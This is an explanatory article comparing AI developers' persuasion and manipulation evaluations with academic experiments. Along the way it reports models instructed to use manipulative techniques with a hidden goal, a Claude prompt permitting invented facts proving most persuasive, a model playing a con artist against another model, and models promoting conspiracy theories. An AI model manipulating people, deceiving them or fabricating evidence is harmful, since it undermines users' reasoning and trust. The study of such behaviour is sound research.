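Experiments on repeated persuasion would need to be very large. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that a short partisan news article or video could affect opinions for up to a week. They estimated that detecting whether the effects of several add up would take an unrealistic number of participants. Conversations with AI have larger effects than news clips, so an experiment on them could be smaller. Researchers would still have to keep thousands of people talking with a chatbot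 for months and compare them with a group whose chatbot took no side.

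## Do the academic results agree with what AI developers report?

The companies that build language models mostly agree with academics that single messages written by AI are about as persuasive as those written by people, or somewhat more. The results on conversations are harder to reconcile, because OpenAI found that GPT-4o changed opinions less than people did, while academics found that newer models were more persuasive than experts. Companies mostly test persuasion to decide whether a model is safe to release, so some of their tests don't include human persuaders.

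### Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human writers

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published in April 2024, reports an experiment that closely resembled the academic ones on single messages. The researchers chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote one claim on each side. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote about 250 words in support, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. Five Claude models wrote texts of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one text and rated the claim again. The experiment had 3,832 participants.

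The human texts changed ratings the most. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, came close, and the difference was not statistically significant. Three people rated each text, which implies about 500 ratings for the human texts and 670 for each model. If the changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.12 points, equivalent to 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment was therefore about as precise as Bai and colleagues' experiment on the smoking ban and could also have missed a modest difference.

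Each model's score was an average over four prompts, including one that asked for logical reasoning and one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources. The prompt that allowed made-up facts was the most persuasive overall. The average therefore probably understates how persuasive Claude 3 Opus could be with its best prompt, though reaching that level might have required letting it make things up.

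The control texts argued against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed anyone's answer. This is a weak control because people who know that water freezes at 0°C will give the same answer both times they are asked, whereas their opinions on space exploration may change without any persuasion. The comparison between Claude and people doesn't depend on this control.

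### OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o

A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. The *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024 describes two sets of experiments on opinions. In the first, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons.

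The meaning of this result depends on how OpenAI defined "better". If it counted every higher average, two equally persuasive sides would each win about six of the twelve comparisons, so three wins for GPT-4o would suggest a slight edge for the professionals. If it counted only significant differences, GPT-4o was clearly ahead on some topics. The card gives no effect sizes, so either interpretation is possible.

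The other experiments tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, with GPT-4o or a person trying to persuade them, and OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed. GPT-4o's clips were 78 percent as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65 percent as effective as those with a person.

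These ratios come without confidence intervals and could be very uncertain. If a conversation with a person moved preferences by 3 points, one with GPT-4o would have moved them by about 2, and a gap of 1 point could easily be due to chance. When OpenAI measured the effect a week later, it was 0.8 percent for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72 percent for its clips, so little or nothing remained.

### What does a percentile against Reddit replies mean?

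OpenAI later used a test called ChangeMyView, which its January 2025 *o3-mini system card* describes in detail. The test used old posts from r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where the University of Zurich team ran its secret experiment, but OpenAI did not write to the forum's users. It collected persuasive replies that people had already written, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations.

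The percentile is the share of randomly drawn pairs, each with one AI reply and one human reply, in which the AI reply has the higher score. For GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, that share was about 80 to 90 percent, so OpenAI placed them in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. Many pairs would tie on a five-point scale, and OpenAI does not explain how it counted ties.

A percentile shows how a reply ranks among the others, but not how far apart the replies are. The next table shows two hypothetical cases in which researchers know how many points each reply moves its readers.

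| Case | Human replies | AI replies | AI's percentile | AI's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half move readers by 1 point, half by 2 | All move readers by 3 points | 100th | 1.5 points |
| B | All move readers by 2 points | 40% move readers by 20 points, 60% by 1 | 40th | 6.6 points |

Nobody can convert a percentile into points of attitude change without knowing the size of the effects. An AI could beat every human reply and still hardly change anyone's mind. It could also be far more persuasive on average even though most of its replies do worse than the human ones, because a few are extremely effective.

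OpenAI's test is even further from measuring attitudes, because evaluators scored only the perceived persuasiveness of the replies and did not report their own opinions.

Applying the same calculation to attitudes could produce a misleading comparison. In the contests with lay and expert persuaders, AI led by 4.1 to 8.2 points, or roughly 0.16 to 0.33 standard deviations. If final attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person who had talked with AI would end up more favorable than a random person who had talked with a human only about 55 to 59 percent of the time. That would place an AI that out-persuaded champion debaters in the 59th percentile at most. Final attitudes differ mainly because people started with different opinions, whereas the scores of Reddit replies depend much more on the replies themselves.

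OpenAI describes the human replies as persuasive, which suggests that it picked ones that had changed the original poster's view. Those would be harder to beat than ordinary replies. But the models may have had an advantage if their training data included the old discussions.

OpenAI described o3-mini as "similarly persuasive to human-written text", which is odd because the model beat a randomly chosen human-written text at least four times in five. OpenAI reserved the term "superhuman" for results well above the 95th percentile. Academics with the same data would probably have reported a clear lead for AI in perceived persuasiveness.

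### Why did OpenAI stop using this test?

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, reports two persuasion tests, both games between AI models. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57 percent of games, often by asking for only $2 or $3. In the other, GPT-4.5 tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 72 percent of the time.

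Neither game tested persuasion on people, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model persuades them. Anthropic had tried using models to judge how persuasive its texts were and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgments. The experiments by Caffier and colleagues, in which GPT-4.5's charity posts raised more money than posts written by people, are better evidence of how the same model affects people.

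OpenAI said in the card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on how people distribute and personalize the content and how often others see it. This fits the academic argument that reach can matter more than persuasiveness. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge severe risks from new models.

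### Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, studies harmful manipulation. This is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a Gemini model that was told to argue for a position and could use manipulative techniques. Others read cards with common arguments about the topic.

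Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both had significantly larger effects than the cards on most measures of belief and behavior. The two models did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out that the newer one was more persuasive. Only 421 people talked with a model. If they were split evenly between the two and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference would be nearly 5 points.

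In March 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger project, with nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini had a hidden goal in both groups, but it was told to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive participants in the other. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

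When Gemini had instructions to use manipulative techniques, 30.3 percent of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8 percent when it had no such instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted. Manipulation seemed to help in a few other cases. It strengthened more people's existing preferences about investments and got more people to switch to the other supplement.

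Gemini was most effective on finance and least effective on health. Without manipulative instructions, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preferences about supplements. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it repetitive, but the cards also worked unusually well for health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

The cards make these results look smaller than academic ones. Suppose cards move people by 4 points and a chat with Gemini moves them by 9. Google DeepMind would compare the 9 points with the 4, whereas academics using an unrelated chat as the control would report an effect of 9 points. The results also can't show whether Gemini is more persuasive than a person, because no participant talked with a person.

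### Comparing single messages with single messages

The table sets out the developers' main tests.

| Developer's test | Compared with | Format | Outcome | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | Lay writers | Single message | Attitude | No significant difference |
| *GPT-4o System Card*, text | Professional articles | Articles and chatbots | Attitude | Not ahead overall |
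| *GPT-4o System Card*, voice | Human clips and conversations | Clips and conversations | Party preference | 78% and 65% of the human effect |
| OpenAI, ChangeMyView | Reddit replies | Single message | Ratings | 80th to 90th percentile |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Information cards | Dialogue | Beliefs, petitions, donations | Ahead on most measures |

Anthropic's result agrees with the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Both compared AI with ordinary people writing for a prize and measured changes in attitude, and neither found a significant difference between AI and people. The agreement is useful because Anthropic tested a newer model on many more subjects.

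OpenAI's comparison with professional writers also roughly fits the academic one with political consultants. GPT-4 was slightly more persuasive than the consultants on average, but about as persuasive when the consultants argued for positions they probably believed in. However, OpenAI's experiment mixed articles with chatbots, so it didn't test only single messages.

Where people rated how persuasive a text was, AI tended to do better than humans. It was rated above the human text in most comparisons in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, scored above the CDC's vaccination posts, and at least matched human arguments in Palmer and Spirling's experiment. GPT-4o was well ahead on ratings but not on attitudes. That difference can't be attributed to the choice of outcome alone, because GPT-4o was compared with Reddit users in the ratings test and with professionals in the attitude test.

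The sources seem to disagree about larger models. Anthropic found that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an academic experiment with 25,982 Americans and ten policy issues, concluded that further increases in model size would make single messages only slightly more persuasive.

Both findings can be right. A new generation of Claude differs from the old one in its training as well as its size. The study of 19 models found a gain of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size. Anthropic's trend therefore supports the claim that newer models are more persuasive better than it supports the claim that larger models are.

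### Comparing conversations with conversations

OpenAI's voice test of GPT-4o conflicts most clearly with the academic results. In that test, AI was less persuasive than people in conversation, but in the contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, it was more persuasive than even elite debaters.

The results most likely differ because one experiment used speech and the other used text, and AI loses most of its speed advantage when it speaks. Losing that advantage could remove AI's lead over experts, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o did worse than people.

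Differences between the models tested could explain some of the remaining disagreement. OpenAI's results date from August 2024, before the more persuasive version of GPT-4o came out. Hackenburg and colleagues also used several newer models and told them to concentrate on facts.

The outcomes measured also differed. Party preferences are probably harder to change than opinions on policy, at least in the United States, where Lin and colleagues found only small effects on support for presidential candidates.

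It is therefore quite possible that GPT-4o was less persuasive than people when speaking in 2024 and that newer models are more persuasive than experts in writing. An experiment in which a newer model and people each spoke to one group and wrote to another would show how much of the difference comes from speech.

Google DeepMind's results fit the academic evidence better. Conversations with Gemini about policy had larger effects than static cards did. Similarly, chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories about assassinations more than a list of facts did.

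The results also partly agree on behavior. Compared with the cards, the conversations about policy significantly increased people's willingness to sign a petition but not their donations. The academic petition experiments likewise found a larger effect on signing than on donations. However, the academics counted signatures on real petitions, while Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues invented the organizations and asked only whether people wanted to sign.

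### What did developers find for the models that beat the experts?

The contests with lay and expert persuaders used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro have reported results that can be compared with the independent ones.

In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o did not out-persuade professional writers, but a group of models that included it beat professional canvassers and champion debaters. The writers had an important advantage over the debaters because they could finish their articles beforehand and include as much information as they liked. If AI beats experts mainly by supplying information faster, experts should do best when they can prepare an article in advance.

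Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's persuasive effects did not come near the alert threshold, the level at which the company looks more closely for a dangerous capability. This doesn't contradict the finding that AI beats experts, because the capability that concerns Google DeepMind is changing beliefs and behavior enough in high-stakes situations to cause severe harm. A model could out-persuade a debating champion about the state pension and still be far from having that capability.

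The two sources share one type of measure, the number of people who switch sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with different groups of people. Google DeepMind also counts switches, but compares them with the number among people who read cards. Its results would be directly comparable with the academic ones if it added a group that talked with human persuaders.

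Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3 Opus provides little evidence about Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.6, which are much newer and competed in live conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a version of GPT-5.4, includes tests for disallowed content and deceptive behavior. These tests don't measure persuasiveness, since a model can change people's minds with true facts and without breaking any rule. The contests themselves compare Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with skilled people.

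Safeguards probably explain little of the disagreement on ordinary policy questions, because models will usually argue about these when asked. They matter more on dangerous subjects. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The differences between models also depend on the subject. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 readily promoted conspiracy theories, while GPT-5.2 usually refused.

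### Do they agree about which techniques work?

Developers and academics both found that evidence persuades people more than emotional appeals do. Anthropic reported that logical reasoning and evidence were more effective than rhetorical and emotional language. In Google DeepMind's conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior. The study of 19 models found that instructing models to give facts changed political attitudes the most.

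Google DeepMind's finding is the weakest of the three because the researchers did not vary the individual techniques, so Gemini may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. Attacks on other groups were correlated with more change in belief, but the researchers tested many such correlations without adjusting for the number of tests.

The results partly conflict on deception. Anthropic found that Claude's texts were more persuasive when it was allowed to invent facts, whereas the study of 19 models found no significant gain from made-up information, though its test was weak. Anthropic also chose unfamiliar subjects, where readers would have struggled to recognize an invented statistic.

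### Whose results deserve more trust?

Developers can test a model before they release it. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, and OpenAI ran its ChangeMyView test on a nearly finished version of o3-mini. Academics usually have to wait for the release and then recruit participants, analyze the data and write a paper. Their results can be out of date by the time a journal publishes them. Bai and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments in 2022 and published them in 2025.

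However, OpenAI has a reason to prefer tests that make its models look less persuasive. Under the policy described in the *GPT-4o System Card*, it would not release a model with a high persuasion risk until safeguards had lowered the risk to medium. There is no sign that OpenAI distorted its results, and it set the thresholds for GPT-4o in advance, but its summaries are too brief for outsiders to check much.

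Other developers have been more open. Anthropic released its claims, texts and persuasiveness scores, so anyone can repeat the analysis. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing everything needed to run its studies, and cautioned that behavior in the lab may not predict behavior elsewhere. The company's researchers later corrected a data-filtering error in their published analysis of manipulative techniques.

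The academic studies aren't fully independent either. The UK AI Security Institute funded the contests with experts, and five of the eight researchers have positions there. Its staff also worked on the study of 19 models, the largest in the field. The institute doesn't sell AI models, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is a government body set up to study the risks of AI, and it has a stake in whether persuasion is one of them.

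Hackenburg and colleagues share their data and code, so other researchers can recalculate the persuasive effects. They have published only 24 of the conversations in full. The institute does not allow researchers to share the rest, because they often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. So outsiders can't check the counts of factual claims, which the leading explanation for AI's advantage depends on.

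### What are developers publishing in 2026?

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes harmful manipulation among the misuse it covers. King says the company plans to study how audio, video, images and autonomous AI agents affect manipulation. Tests with audio would be especially useful because the only developer results on spoken persuasion described above are from tests of GPT-4o in 2024.

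Developers also publish reports on how people misuse their models. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one that Anthropic released in September 2026. These reports draw on the companies' own records, which academics can't see. But detecting a covert influence operation doesn't show how many people it persuaded.
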